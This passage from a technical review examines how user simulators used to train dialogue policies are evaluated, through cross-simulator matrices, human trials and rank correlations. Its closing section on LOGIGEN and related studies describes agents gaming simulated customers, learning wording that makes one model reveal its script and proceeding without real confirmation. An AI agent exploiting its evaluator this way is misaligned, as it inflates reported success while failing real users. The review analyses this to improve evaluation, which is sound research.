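The policies ranked as hoped. Both NUS policies beat both ABUS policies, and within each pair the policy chosen on the unseen simulator did better. But with 250 dialogues per policy, each rate has a standard error of 1.6 to 2.0 points. The gap between the top and bottom policies is 4.9 points with a standard error of 2.6. That is about 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96, and it is the most favourable of the six possible comparisons. Pooling the two policies from each simulator gives 92.6% for NUS and 89.3% for ABUS, a gap of about 3.4 points, or slightly more than 1.8 standard errors.

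Training on NUS probably produced a somewhat better policy for human users, but the test is inconclusive. The evidence for choosing policies by testing them on an unseen simulator is weaker. The advantage was 1.6 points in one pair and 1.5 in the other, each well under one standard error, and a 1.5-point gap would need roughly 2,800 dialogues per policy to reach statistical significance. The policies in the first pair also differ in length of training. The method makes sense on general grounds, and these results are consistent with it but add little support.

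There is better evidence that the gap between the policies was much smaller with human users. Policies trained on ABUS scored 51 points lower than those trained on NUS when tested with NUS, but about 3 points lower when tested with people. The ABUS-trained policy that scored 71.5% with NUS scored 90.0% with people. It scored at least 97% with ABUS, so even its score with the simulator it was trained on was closer to the human result. The comparison is somewhat unfair to NUS, because the human callers only had goals that some restaurant could meet, while simulated users sometimes asked for a restaurant that did not exist. Even so, a policy that failed in more than half its dialogues with NUS did not generally fail with people.

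### Parsing errors or a bad policy

Some of the failures with NUS may have come mainly from parsing errors rather than from how the simulated user behaved. ABUS gave the agent exact dialogue acts, whereas NUS gave it sentences, and a parser built from text patterns misses any phrasing the patterns don't cover.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the agent asks about price and NUS writes "I'm easy on that". If the parser finds nothing in this reply, the agent treats the question as unanswered. A policy trained on exact dialogue acts may then ask again, and NUS may keep giving similar answers until the dialogue runs out of turns. This would produce the long, failed dialogues that the rewards suggest.

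The experiment has no condition that separates the parser's effect from the policy's, such as ABUS with its acts turned into text and parsed back. However, the NUS policies used the same kind of parser and succeeded 96.6% of the time, so the sentences nearly always contained enough readable information to finish the task. Parsing errors may still have put the agent in situations it had never met in training, but it is unknown how many of the 51 points come from this and how many from the user's other habits. Adding artificial errors to ABUS would help the agent handle parsing errors but not those habits.

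*GenTUS* (Lin, Geishauser and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment that changed the simulated user's wording but not its behaviour. The experiment used MultiWOZ, a collection of about 10,000 written conversations on topics such as hotels, restaurants and trains. One rule-based simulator was given two ways of turning its acts into sentences: fixed templates (ABUS-T) and a neural text generator (ABUS-S). A policy trained on the template version succeeded in 78% of dialogues with that version and 63% with the neural one. Because the user's rules were the same in both, the 15-point drop comes from the wording and the agent's difficulty in understanding it.

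The policy trained on the neural version scored only 57% when tested on that version, less than the policy trained on the template version. The researchers attribute this to the generator more often leaving out or inventing information, which makes the policy hard to train. If the parser had been the whole problem with NUS, the policies trained on NUS might have struggled too, but they did not. This suggests that the ABUS policies also lacked something besides practice with misread sentences, but the evidence is weak because the two experiments used different tasks, parsers and learning algorithms.

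### From testing policies to ranking simulators

Comparing a simulator's replies with recorded human ones is the direct way to judge it, but Kreyssig and colleagues thought this unfair to ABUS, since developers train learned simulators to match recordings and nobody trains ABUS that way. They argued that the only fair comparison was indirect, through the policies each simulator produces. (Direct scoring has not gone away. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) reports human-likeness and similarity to real replies, not goal completion, even for task-oriented dialogues.)

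In 2005, Schatzmann and colleagues claimed that a good simulator produces policies that work elsewhere. Kreyssig and colleagues used the indirect method to reason in the opposite direction, taking a policy's success with every simulator as a sign that its training simulator was diverse and realistic. This does not follow from the 2005 claim, because a policy can transfer well for other reasons.

Hou, Fang and colleagues turned this reasoning into a number in *A Corpus-free State2Seq User Simulator for Task-oriented Dialogue* (2019). This was the column average described earlier. Their own simulator, State2Seq, was meant for developers with no recordings. A program first generates conversations between a rule-based user and an agent that is still learning, so that the agent makes some clumsy moves as well as sensible ones. A neural network then learns the user's side. They compared it with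 an agenda-based simulator, two versions of the 2016 neural design by El Asri and colleagues (Seq2Seq), and a simpler variant of their own called State2MLC. Each figure below is a policy's average success rate over the simulators:

| Training simulator | Film tickets | Restaurant tables |
|---|---|---|
| State2Seq | 0.551 | 0.524 |
| State2MLC | 0.487 | 0.305 |
| Agenda-based | 0.438 | 0.508 |
| Seq2Seq with attention | 0.430 | 0.514 |
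| Seq2Seq | 0.412 | 0.501 |

State2Seq comes first in both tasks, by a wide margin for films and by a single point for restaurants. State2MLC is second in one and last in the other. (Hou and colleagues give the improvement over the agenda-based simulator for films as 6.36 points, but the table has 11.3. The smaller figure is about the gap between their own two simulators.)

They published only the averages, so the individual mismatch losses are unknown. However, they also reported each policy's average score with its own simulator during training on the film task, which was 0.81 for the agenda-based simulator and 0.80 for State2Seq. If the final scores were similar to these, a rough estimate is that the agenda-based policy averaged about 0.34 with the other four simulators and the State2Seq policy about 0.49, which would be a considerable difference in how well they transfer.

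One of their examples suggests a possible cause. The simulated user asks which theatre is available, and the agent asks which theatre the user would like. The agenda-based user and the agent then repeat their questions endlessly. The State2Seq user instead replies that it wants to see the film in Seattle. This moves the conversation forward, so an agent in training can learn what to do next instead of learning nothing from the loop.

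One weakness of the average, however, is that four of the five test users are neural networks, and at least two of those work badly. When Hou and colleagues ran a rule-based agent with each simulator on the film task, it succeeded in 39% of dialogues with the agenda-based user, 6% with Seq2Seq and none with Seq2Seq with attention. A policy can therefore improve its average by learning to cope with bad simulators.

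Their human test favoured State2Seq, 0.778 to 0.571. With 50 dialogues per policy, the standard error of the difference would be 0.09, so the difference is probably real. But the testers were two domain experts, and the true counts are uncertain because neither rate is possible with exactly 50 dialogues.

### Two rankings that disagree

Lin and colleagues tested policies trained with each simulator on every simulator, then ran a much larger human trial. Besides the two versions of ABUS, they used GenTUS, a single neural network that chooses the user's dialogue acts and writes the sentence. Each cell of the resulting matrix combines results from five policies, with 400 dialogues per policy. In the human trial, the policy that had done best with its own simulator held 300 dialogues with people.

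| Testing user | Trained on ABUS-T | Trained on ABUS-S | Trained on GenTUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABUS-T | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| ABUS-S | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| GenTUS | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Average of the three | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| People | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.86 |

The averages rank the three simulators in the reverse of the order that people gave. The policy trained with GenTUS had the lowest average but did significantly better with people than the policy trained with either version of ABUS. The difference between the two ABUS policies was not significant, so their order could be chance. The most likely reason for the reversal is that two of the three simulated users follow the ABUS rules and people do not, so the averages favor policies trained on those rules.

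The same group helped build the *ConvLab-3* toolkit. Its matrix replaces ABUS-S with TUS, a learned simulator that produces dialogue acts but no text. *Domain-independent User Simulation with Transformers for Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (Lin, 2021) had presented TUS as a rival to rule-based simulators and as able to handle topics absent from its training data.

| Testing simulator | Trained on ABUS | Trained on TUS | Trained on GenTUS |
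|---|---|---|---|
| ABUS | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| TUS | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| GenTUS | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Average of the three | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Now GenTUS comes first and ABUS last. The first experiment tested on two rule-based users and one learned one, and the second on one rule-based user and two learned ones. This change may not be the only cause of the new ranking, because the agents also differed between the experiments.

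The same table shows how easily a simulator's difficulty can be mistaken for overfitting. The ABUS policy falls from 0.93 with ABUS to 0.56 with GenTUS, a transfer drop of 0.37. The policy trained on GenTUS scores only 0.63 with GenTUS, so 0.30 of the drop is due to difficulty and 0.07 is mismatch loss. In the 2018 experiment, most of the 54-point transfer drop was mismatch loss, a difference that can't be seen from the sizes of the two drops alone.

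### Why a harder simulator can look better

The confusion is clearest in a later test with a language-model simulator. Luo, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DuetSim*, used two large language models to play one user: the first drafts the user's dialogue acts, and the second checks them against a list of common mistakes and sends faulty drafts back. They trained one agent on this simulator and one on ABUS, with these success rates:

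| Testing simulator | Trained on ABUS | Trained on DuetSim |
|---|---|---|
| ABUS | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| DuetSim | 0.41 | 0.46 |

Luo and colleagues concluded that training on DuetSim greatly improves generalisation, because the DuetSim policy scored 0.83 on ABUS while the ABUS policy scored 0.41 on DuetSim. But those scores come from two different simulated users. On each simulator, the policy trained on the other one scores 5 points lower than the policy trained on it, so the mismatch loss is the same in both directions. Even those 5 points may be noise, because each result averages 100 dialogues, which gives the gaps standard errors of about 5 points on ABUS and 7 on DuetSim.

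Some algebra shows why the comparison misleads. Let $D_A$ be the transfer drop of the policy trained on $A$ when it moves to $B$, and $D_B$ the drop of the other policy when it moves to $A$. Then

$$D_A - D_B = \big[J(p_A,A) + J(p_B,A)\big] - \big[J(p_A,B) + J(p_B,B)\big].$$

The right-hand side is the two policies' total score with $A$ minus their total with $B$, which measures how much easier $A$ is for them. With ABUS as $A$ and DuetSim as $B$, the left side is 0.47 − (−0.37) = 0.84 and the right side is 1.71 − 0.87 = 0.84. If one policy drops much more than the other, the difference alone shows only that it trained on the easier user.

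A simulator can be hard for an agent because it is faulty. Removing the checking model from DuetSim made the simulator both worse and harder. In one example from Luo and colleagues, the simulated user without the checker asks what food a restaurant serves without saying which restaurant. The agent answers about the wrong one, and the dialogue counts as a failure. A fixed rule-based agent had a success rate of 97% with ABUS, 74% with the best version of DuetSim, 67% with the same version without its checker, and 28% with a version built on the weaker model Llama 2.

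Liu, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *A Generative User Simulator with GPT-based Architecture and Goal State Tracking*, demonstrated, apparently without intending to, that transfer drop can be a misleading measure of a policy's quality. Their simulator, GUS, tracks which parts of the user's goal remain. They also built a version without this tracking, which tends to skip things and repeat itself. A policy trained on the faulty version succeeded in 50% of dialogues with it, 78% with GUS and 79% with ABUS. Its transfer drop would suggest that it generalises very well, since it did far better with both unseen simulators than with its own, but policies trained on the complete GUS did slightly better with both GUS and ABUS, at about 80%.

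In a footnote, Liu and colleagues describe the common practice as reading such tables row by row. Their rows are policies, so this means following one policy from user to user, which is the comparison that mixes in difficulty. Their experiment also has a safeguard that most others lack, the scores of the agent before any reinforcement learning, when it had only learned to imitate recorded dialogues. The success rates after training average three runs:

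| Testing simulator | Before reinforcement learning | After training on ABUS | After training on GUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABUS | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.801 |
| GUS | 0.736 | 0.735 | 0.802 |

Training on ABUS barely changed the agent's average success rate on either simulator. The training was ineffective, so the agent had no gain on ABUS that could fail to carry over to GUS. Without the first column, the mismatch loss of 6.7 points on GUS could be mistaken for mild overfitting to ABUS.

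Holding the testing user fixed removes the simplest form of the error, but a simulator with an odd demand can still score better. For example, one simulated caller might behave exactly like real people except that it won't answer unless the agent says "please", while another behaves exactly like real people. A policy trained on the first learns to say "please" and succeeds 95% of the time with both callers, but one trained on the second succeeds 95% of the time with its own caller and never with the first. The transfer drops, mismatch losses and averages would all rank the first simulator higher, even though the two policies would do equally well with people.

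The 2018 matrix shows much the same pattern. Policies trained on either simulator score high with ABUS, but only those trained on NUS score high with NUS. This result would appear if NUS were realistic, or if it had peculiar phrasing that only its own policies had learned to handle. The gap of about 3 points with human callers suggests that much of the 51-point loss was specific to NUS.

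## Six simulators, six policies and a human test

A matrix with two or three simulators has too few policies to show whether its averages predict results with people. In *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems*, Shi, Qian, Wang and Yu built six simulated restaurant customers, trained a policy on each, ran all 36 pairings and then had 100 crowd workers try each policy. The average over the six simulators ranked the policies in nearly the same order as the crowd workers did, while each policy's score with its own simulator barely predicted the workers' ranking. The average's success depended on which simulators it included.

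### Choosing what to say and how to word it

The task comes from the restaurant part of MultiWOZ, which has 1,310 dialogues. A typical user wants a moderately priced Italian restaurant in the east and a table for five at 12:15 on Monday. The researchers sorted everything the recorded users said into seven dialogue acts: describing the restaurant they want, changing that description, asking for another option ("anything else"), asking for information, booking a table, changing the booking time, and saying goodbye.

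A simulated user has to choose an act and then put it into words, and the six simulators combine different methods for these two steps. Three choose acts with an agenda and hand-written rules. The other three are learned simulators, in which a neural network tracks what the agent has offered and asked, and uses this and the user's goal to determine what comes next.

To word a sentence, a simulator can fill in a human-written template, retrieve a real user's sentence from a similar point in a recorded dialogue, or generate a new one with a neural network. The last simulator, SLE, generates a sentence from the conversation without first choosing an act.

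| Simulator | Choice of act | Wording | Vocabulary (words) | Judges' overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgenT | Agenda | Templates | 180 | 4.50 |
| AgenR | Agenda | Retrieved | 383 | 3.74 |
| AgenG | Agenda | Generated | 159 | 3.36 |
| SLT | Learned | Templates | 192 | 4.74 |
| SLR | Learned | Retrieved | 346 | 4.01 |
| SLE | Learned | One network for both steps | 205 | 2.64 |

The ratings come from ten volunteers, who each read five dialogues per simulator. In every dialogue, the simulated user talked to the same hand-written agent.

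The six policies were all trained the same way. Each could choose among six acts, such as presenting a restaurant or asking for booking details. It earned 1 point for success, lost 1 for failure, and lost 0.1 for each additional turn, with a limit of ten turns. Training used policy gradient, which makes actions more likely when a high total reward follows them and less likely when a low one does. Each policy's input included a count of every word in the user's latest sentence, so the policy could respond to the wording as well as to what the language-understanding component had extracted.

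The researchers had already fixed one gap in coverage. In the recorded goals, users wanted information twice as often as a booking, and in early runs this pushed the policies towards giving information. The researchers added booking goals until they were as common as information goals.

### Reading the matrix

Each cell gives the success rate over 200 dialogues.

| Testing simulator | AgenR policy | AgenG policy | AgenT policy | SLR policy | SLT policy | SLE policy |
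|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgenR | 0.900 | 0.785 | 0.540 | 0.230 | 0.230 | 0.235 |
| AgenG | 0.975 | 0.950 | 0.725 | 0.300 | 0.355 | 0.200 |
| AgenT | 0.960 | 0.790 | 0.975 | 0.300 | 0.305 | 0.200 |
| SLR | 0.975 | 0.965 | 0.925 | 0.935 | 0.975 | 0.630 |
| SLT | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.965 | 0.990 | 0.730 |
| SLE | 0.820 | 0.815 | 0.770 | 0.705 | 0.840 | 0.770 |
| Average of all six | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.820 | 0.573 | 0.616 | 0.461 |
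| Average without its own simulator | 0.943 | 0.868 | 0.789 | 0.500 | 0.541 | 0.399 |

With the AgenT simulator, the policy trained on AgenT succeeds in 97.5% of dialogues and the policy trained on SLT succeeds in 30.5%, a mismatch loss of 67 percentage points. The SLT policy succeeds in 99.0% of dialogues with its own simulator, so its transfer drop is 68.5 points. Only 1.5 of those points come from the difference in difficulty between the two simulators.

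The other cells in that corner of the table are similar. When policies trained on learned users are tested with agenda-based users, the nine mismatch losses range from 0.595 to 0.775 and average 0.68. When policies trained on agenda-based users are tested with learned users, the losses range from −0.05 to 0.01, so these policies do about as well as those trained on the learned users themselves. This one-way transfer persists when the testing user is held fixed, unlike the one Luo and colleagues claimed for DuetSim.

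The AgenT policy scores only 0.540 with AgenR, a mismatch loss of 0.36, although AgenT and AgenR choose their acts by the same rules and differ only in wording. Retrieval alone can't explain the loss, because the AgenT policy scores 0.925 with SLR, which also retrieves its sentences. The cause may be the retrieved wording of particular acts that the agenda-based simulators choose more often than the learned simulators do. A policy that takes word counts as input could easily come to rely on the exact words of a template, and then miss the same request when a real user phrases it differently.

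The diagonal entries, which pair each policy with the simulator it trained on, are the highest in their rows for only three of the six simulators (AgenT, AgenR and SLT) and the highest in their columns for only two policies. This contradicts Shi and colleagues' remark that the diagonal is usually the highest, meaning that each policy does best with its own simulator. With the AgenG user, the AgenR policy beats the AgenG policy. With SLR, three other policies beat the SLR policy, and with SLE, the SLE policy ties for fourth place.

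In five of the six rows, the diagonal entry and its best rival are less than two standard errors apart, which is too close to call. The exception is the AgenR row, where the policy trained on that simulator clearly wins, with 0.900 against 0.785. The matrix therefore mainly shows a split between two families of simulators, learned and agenda-based. A policy trained on a learned user works with other learned users and fails with agenda-based ones, and which learned user it trained on matters much less.

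The AgenR policy has the highest average score of the six. Its lowest score is 0.820, with the SLE simulator, and no policy scores above 0.840 with SLE. A developer who ranked the policies by each one's score with its own simulator would have put this policy fifth, with 0.900.

Both average rows rank the policies in the same order. Leaving out the diagonal is the stricter choice, because a score on the training simulator doesn't measure transfer. It lowers the SLT policy's average by about 0.08 and slightly raises the AgenR policy's.

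### What the crowd workers found

Each of the 600 workers received a goal similar to the simulated users' goals, talked to one of the six agents, and then said whether the agent had solved the problem. A "yes" counted as 1, "partially" as 0.5 and "no" as 0. The solved ratio is the average of these scores, and its 95% intervals range from ±0.05 to ±0.07.

| Policy | With its own simulator | Average of all six | Solved ratio with people |
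|---|---|---|---|
| AgenR | 0.925 | 0.936 | 0.906 |
| AgenG | 0.980 | 0.882 | 0.904 |
| SLR | 0.965 | 0.573 | 0.823 |
| AgenT | 0.983 | 0.820 | 0.814 |
| SLT | 0.978 | 0.616 | 0.781 |
| SLE | 0.798 | 0.461 | 0.607 |

The own-simulator scores come from a separate run of 100 dialogues after training, which is why they differ a little from the diagonal.

Spearman's rank correlation measures how far two rankings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. With $d$ as the difference between a policy's two ranks and $n$ as the number of policies,

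$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

The average and the crowd workers agree on the places of AgenR, AgenG and SLE. SLR is two places apart in the two rankings, and AgenT and SLT are one place apart each, so $\sum d^2 = 4 + 1 + 1 = 6$ and

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{36}{210} \approx 0.83.$$

Leaving out the diagonal gives the same figure. For the own-simulator scores, $\sum d^2 = 30$ and $\rho \approx 0.14$. If the diagonal of the matrix replaces the separate run, the correlation drops to −0.09, although only the batch of dialogues differs. The own-simulator scores are so close together that a second batch changes their order.

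These correlations use only six policies, so two unrelated rankings would reach at least 0.83 about 3% of the time (21 of the 720 possible orders). The human ranking is also uncertain. The top two policies differ by only 0.002, and swapping them would lower the correlation to 0.77. Swapping SLR and AgenT, which differ by 0.009, would raise it to 0.94. Every measure ranks the SLE policy last, which makes all of them look better than they are. Without that policy, the correlation is 0.70 for the average and −0.50 for the own-simulator score.

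The workers also rated their satisfaction, and these ratings correlated at 0.94 with the average and 0.31 with the own-simulator score. This is only weak confirmation, because the same people gave both answers.

In training, each extra turn reduced the policy's reward by 0.1, on the assumption that users like short conversations. In the human test, the AgenG and SLE policies had dialogues of nearly equal length (9.48 and 9.44), but the workers rated AgenG the most efficient of the six policies and SLE the least. The researchers suggest that some people prefer to give their requirements over several turns.

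### A different pool and a different winner

This matrix is large enough to test how much an average depends on the pool of simulators behind it. Splitting it into its two families gives:

| Policy | Average, three agenda-based users | Average, three learned users | Solved ratio with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgenR | 0.945 | 0.927 | 0.906 |
| AgenG | 0.842 | 0.922 | 0.904 |
| SLR | 0.277 | 0.868 | 0.823 |
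| AgenT | 0.747 | 0.893 | 0.814 |
| SLT | 0.297 | 0.935 | 0.781 |
| SLE | 0.212 | 0.710 | 0.607 |

A team that had built only the three learned simulators would have run a proper cross-simulator test and found the SLT policy narrowly ahead of the AgenR policy, 0.935 to 0.927. But people solved 0.906 of their tasks with the AgenR policy and 0.781 with the SLT policy. The simulators' difference of 0.008 is well within chance, so a careful team would have called it a tie, but the difference with people is nearly three standard errors. Dropping the SLT simulator, so that neither policy is tested on the simulator it was trained with, still leaves the SLT policy ahead by 0.01. Across all six policies, results from the remaining two simulators have a correlation of only 0.37 with results from the crowd workers.

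The three agenda-based users alone give the same ranking as all six users together, and so does AgenG by itself, so the correlation is 0.83 in each case. The agenda-based users have the most influence on the overall average because scores with them range from 0.21 to 0.95, while scores with the learned users range from 0.71 to 0.94. The average worked because some users in the pool behaved in ways the learned ones did not. The number of simulators mattered much less. Without the human test, nobody could have known which simulators gave a reliable ranking.

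Tests with the agenda-based users rank the policies in roughly the same order as tests with the crowd workers, but the sizes of the gaps are badly wrong. The AgenR policy leads the SLT policy by 0.65 with the agenda-based users and by 0.125 with the crowd workers.

A later experiment found the same problem with a different policy. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *One Cannot Stand for Everyone!*, reused the six simulators and added one built on GPT, an early language model, which they fine-tuned first on dialogues from the agenda-based simulators and then on the recorded ones. The policy trained with the GPT simulator averaged 0.943 with SLT, SLR and SLE, none of which it had seen in training. That was higher than both the SLT policy and the AgenR policy. With human testers, however, it succeeded in 58% of dialogues and the AgenR policy in 84%, a gap of about three standard errors with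 50 dialogues each. Testing the GPT-trained policy on three unseen simulators therefore still ranked it above a policy that did better with people.

### The question the learned users rarely asked

To find the cause, Shi and colleagues counted how often each simulator used each of the seven user acts. The agenda-based simulators have an explicit rule for "anything else", and the learned ones do not.

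One published sample dialogue shows what this act does. The user wants Chinese food in the centre of town, and the agent suggests a restaurant called Charlie Chan. The user asks "are there any other options?", and the agent suggests the Jinling Noodle Bar. The user then books a table there.

A learned user would most likely have accepted Charlie Chan and gone on to the booking. A policy trained on such users learns that a suggestion is followed by a request for information or a table. It gets little practice at searching again, so its response is largely a guess when a user asks for another restaurant. This is missing coverage as defined earlier, because what the policy learned about its training users is correct.

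The researchers say elsewhere that the learned simulators capture the major paths in the recordings but don't explore all the possible ones. This can remove an act altogether. Suppose that after a suggestion, 80% of recorded users move on and 20% ask for something else. A network that always picks the most likely act will move on every time, so training will never include the requests for something else. Sampling acts in proportion to their probabilities would keep those requests.

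That difference may help explain why policies trained on the learned user transferred better in the 2018 experiment by Kreyssig and colleagues. Their learned simulator drew every word at random, so less common replies had a chance to appear. In any case, the two results together mean that the labels "rule-based" and "learned" are poor predictors of which policies will transfer. Transfer depends on what a particular simulator does, and an agenda with a rule for asking again may be more varied on that point than a network trained on real conversations.

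The explanation fits the matrix, but the evidence for it is indirect. A direct test would add the missing act to SLT, train a new policy and check whether performance with the agenda-based users recovers. Shi and colleagues don't report such a test, or how often the crowd workers asked for another option.

A rough calculation suggests that agenda-based simulators do unfamiliar things more often than real users do. If the SLT policy failed whenever the user did something unfamiliar and succeeded otherwise, its score of 0.305 with AgenT would mean that about 70% of those dialogues contain something unfamiliar. Its solved ratio of 0.781 with crowd workers would mean that about 22% of theirs do. Both figures are crude, because people can rephrase a question or accept the first restaurant, and some of the failures must have other causes. But the difference would explain why agenda-based simulators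 rank the policies sensibly while exaggerating the gaps between them.

The size of the gap between policies in human tests also depends on what counts as success. Liu and colleagues had five volunteers try the policies on 50 goals, and each volunteer used the same ten goals for every agent. The AgenR policy succeeded in 84% of dialogues, the AgenT policy in 76% and the SLT policy in 34%. Their simulated scores for these three policies match the 2019 matrix in every cell, so they are almost certainly the same policies. The order is the same as in the first human test, but the SLT policy now trails the AgenR policy by 50 points, up from 12.5.

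The volunteers used stricter criteria than the crowd workers. The agent had to understand the whole goal and supply everything the user requested, and the volunteers also checked whether each of its acts suited what the user had just said. After "anything else", for example, the agent could only present a result or say that there were no others. A crowd worker who asked for another restaurant, got a muddled answer and booked the first one might still have answered "yes" or "partially", but the stricter criteria would count that dialogue as a failure. Thirty of the 50 goals were also relatively complex, which would have given the agents more chances to go wrong. By this standard, the agenda-based users' average of 0.297 for the SLT policy looks roughly accurate.

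### The best-rated simulator trained one of the weaker policies

The ten volunteers who read simulated dialogues in the 2019 study gave SLT the highest overall rating, 4.74. It also came first for fluency, coherence and keeping to its goal. But the policy trained with it came fifth of six with the crowd workers. AgenG had the second-lowest overall rating, 3.36, but its policy nearly tied for first.

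Across all six simulators, the correlation between the overall rating and the solved ratio is −0.09. Without SLE, which did badly on both, it is −0.9. The results show that a well-rated simulator does not necessarily train a good policy, but five simulators are too few to conclude that well-rated simulators train worse policies, especially since SLE was excluded after the results were known.

The cause that Shi and colleagues found explains why. A judge rates one dialogue at a time, and a user who accepts the first suggestion and books a table is believable. The fault appears only over hundreds of dialogues, in which hardly any users ask for a second suggestion. A policy trains on all of those dialogues, so the omission affects what it learns.

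Judges may also mark a simulator down for traits that help training. The researchers attribute the AgenR policy's lead over the AgenT policy to more varied language, which is reasonable, since retrieval doubled the vocabulary. But AgenG had the smallest vocabulary, 159 words, and its policy beat the AgenT policy by nearly the same margin, 0.904 to 0.814. The volunteers found AgenG's sentences less fluent and less coherent than AgenT's. Perhaps training on those flawed sentences helped the policy cope with unclear input, as speech-recognition noise did in Lemon and Liu's experiment, but the study did not test this.

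The ratings may also be unreliable. In *Assessing Dialog System User Simulation Evaluation Measures Using Human Judges*, Ai and Litman (2008) asked 30 college students to rate dialogues between a physics tutor and either real or simulated students. Two judges who read the same dialogue gave it the same score on a five-point scale in only 23% to 39% of cases, depending on the question. Some judges had mistaken ideas about how to tell humans from programs, with 16% thinking that humans write longer answers and 9% that only humans admit they don't know. On average, the judges still rated the real students highest on most questions and the simulated student that answered at random lowest, but only the random student's ratings differed significantly from the others.

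A panel like this can pick out a broken simulator, as the 2019 volunteers did with SLE, but it may not separate two decent ones. The difference between 4.74 for SLT and 4.50 for AgenT could well be noise, and Shi and colleagues give no error margins. The difference of 1.38 between SLT and AgenG is harder to dismiss, and more reliable judges would probably have confirmed it. But even they would have been rating how believable the dialogues were, not how much a policy can learn from them.

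Ai and colleagues measured coverage more directly in the tutoring experiment described earlier, where a partly random student trained a better policy than a realistic one. They listed the situations that came up often in the test and counted how many had also come up often in training. The share was 76.3% for the partly random student, 70.1% for the realistic one and 65.2% for the fully random one, and the policies ranked in the same order. The list was easy to make because the test user was a simulator. For human users, a developer would first need dialogues between people and the new agent, because an older agent may never have given them a reason to ask for something else.

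## A tool-using agent that learned the habits of one language model

The six simulated restaurant customers had small vocabularies and few habits, so a policy could come to depend on them fairly easily. An agent may also come to depend on the habits of a large language model, even though such a model can word the same request in countless ways. In *LOGIGEN* (March 2026), researchers at Baidu and Tsinghua University trained a customer-service agent with one language model playing the customer. The agent kept doing well with that customer, but when a second language model played the customer, the agent's success rose for a while and then fell as training continued.

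### A customer with a script and an agent with a database

The agent has a written company policy and tools for reading and changing records in a database. At each turn it either calls a tool or sends the customer a message. The set-up follows τ-bench, a benchmark of airline and retail customer service in which a language model plays the customer.

The customer works from a script that the agent can't see. In one example, a company director planning a trip to a board meeting wants a business-class flight for under $500, because directors can book flights that cheap without a manager's approval, and then a backup hotel for about $250. The director doesn't know the flight codes and must ask for options. The director also can't mention the hotel until the agent has booked the flight, summarised the bookings and offered more help. General instructions tell the language model to write one line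 at a time, reveal only what the current step needs and never make up an order number.

Nobody grades the conversation. A program compares the database at the end with a target, the database as it should look after correct service. Let $\text{DIFF}(s, s^*)$ be the number of rows that appear in only one of the two databases, leaving out technical details such as timestamps, and let $\Delta_0$ be this number at the start. Progress after turn $t$ is then

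$$P_t = 1 - \frac{\min\big(\text{DIFF}(s_t, s^*),\, \Delta_0\big)}{\Delta_0}.$$

Suppose the director's task needed just two new rows, one for the flight and one for the hotel. Booking the right flight would raise $P$ from 0 to 0.5, and booking the right hotel would raise it to 1. A wrong flight would add a row that isn't in the target, so $P$ would stay at 0. The agent's reward for each tool call is the change in $P$, and it receives a penalty for trying to break a company rule. The dialogue counts as a success only if no differences remain.

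### Why checking the database is not enough

This check prevents an agent from earning points by sounding helpful without booking anything, which could happen if a language model graded the conversation. But the check covers only the final records, so an agent can still pass using methods that work with only one simulated customer.

Suppose the agent succeeds only if the customer reveals the necessary details, which happens with probability $h$, and the agent acts correctly once it has them, which happens with probability $c$. The success rate is then $h \times c$. Improving $c$ takes real skill and helps with any customer, whereas $h$ depends on how this particular customer reacts to the agent's wording. The reward doesn't distinguish between a gain in $c$ and a gain in $h$ that raise the success rate by the same amount.

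For example, suppose $c$ stays at 0.8 and $h$ starts at 0.6, whether the training model or a second model plays the customer. The agent succeeds in 48% of dialogues with each. The agent then learns that "Please confirm the remaining requests on your list" makes the training model recite its whole script, despite instructions not to, and $h$ rises to 0.9. The second model misinterprets the question, and its $h$ falls to 0.5. Success rises to 72% with the training model and falls to 40% with the second. Every booking counted in the 72% is genuine, so checking the database would not reveal the problem.

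*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that an agent could also exploit simulated users' tendency to agree with its mistakes. *Not Every User Says It All* measured something close to this on retail tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Its agent trained with a cooperative simulated customer and a reward that checked only the final database. The researchers tested the agent before and after training by replacing the customer's "yes" with a marker that the reply was inaudible. Before training, the agent asked again 74% of the time and went ahead anyway 18% of the time. After training, it went ahead 78% of the time. It had presumably learned that the simulated customer nearly always agrees, so the answer made little difference. This real case resembles the invented booking agent from earlier.

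The check itself can also be wrong. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) notes that later audits found faults in the tasks and rewards of the original τ-bench. An agent trained on faulty tasks could learn the faults, and changing the simulated customer would not expose them.

### One customer at two temperatures

To look for such "user-simulator hacking", LOGIGEN trained two agents that differed only in how predictable their simulated customer was. Both started from Qwen 32B, an openly available language model, and skipped the usual first stage of imitating successful dialogues. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in both runs, but its sampling temperature, which controls how much chance enters its choice of words, was 0.1 in one and 1.0 in the other. During training, LOGIGEN tested both agents on τ²-bench with the customer played by either DeepSeek-V3.2 or OpenAI's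 GPT-4.1, which neither agent had trained with.

The agent trained with the low-temperature customer earned more reward in training, and sooner. Its test scores with DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed high to the end, but its scores with GPT-4.1 rose and then fell. In the retail tasks, they peaked at around step 600 to 700 and then declined sharply. The agent trained with the high-temperature customer earned less reward in training, but its scores with GPT-4.1 held steady or kept improving, and it eventually overtook the other agent.

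The mismatch loss on GPT-4.1 is unknown because the experiment trained no agent with GPT-4.1. But overfitting can still be distinguished from difficulty in these curves. A difficult customer would lower both agents' scores at every stage of training, and here one agent got worse with the same customer while the other did not. The steady scores with DeepSeek-V3.2 also make it unlikely that long training had damaged the agent in general.

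The training rewards are weaker evidence. The researchers treat the higher reward at low temperature as a likely sign of exploitation, but the two agents talked to different customers, and the low-temperature customer may just have been easier to deal with. It probably made fewer random mistakes, such as forgetting a request.

A predictable customer also makes honest learning faster. The training algorithm, a variant of a method called GRPO, has the agent attempt the same task several times and scores each attempt against the others:

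$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

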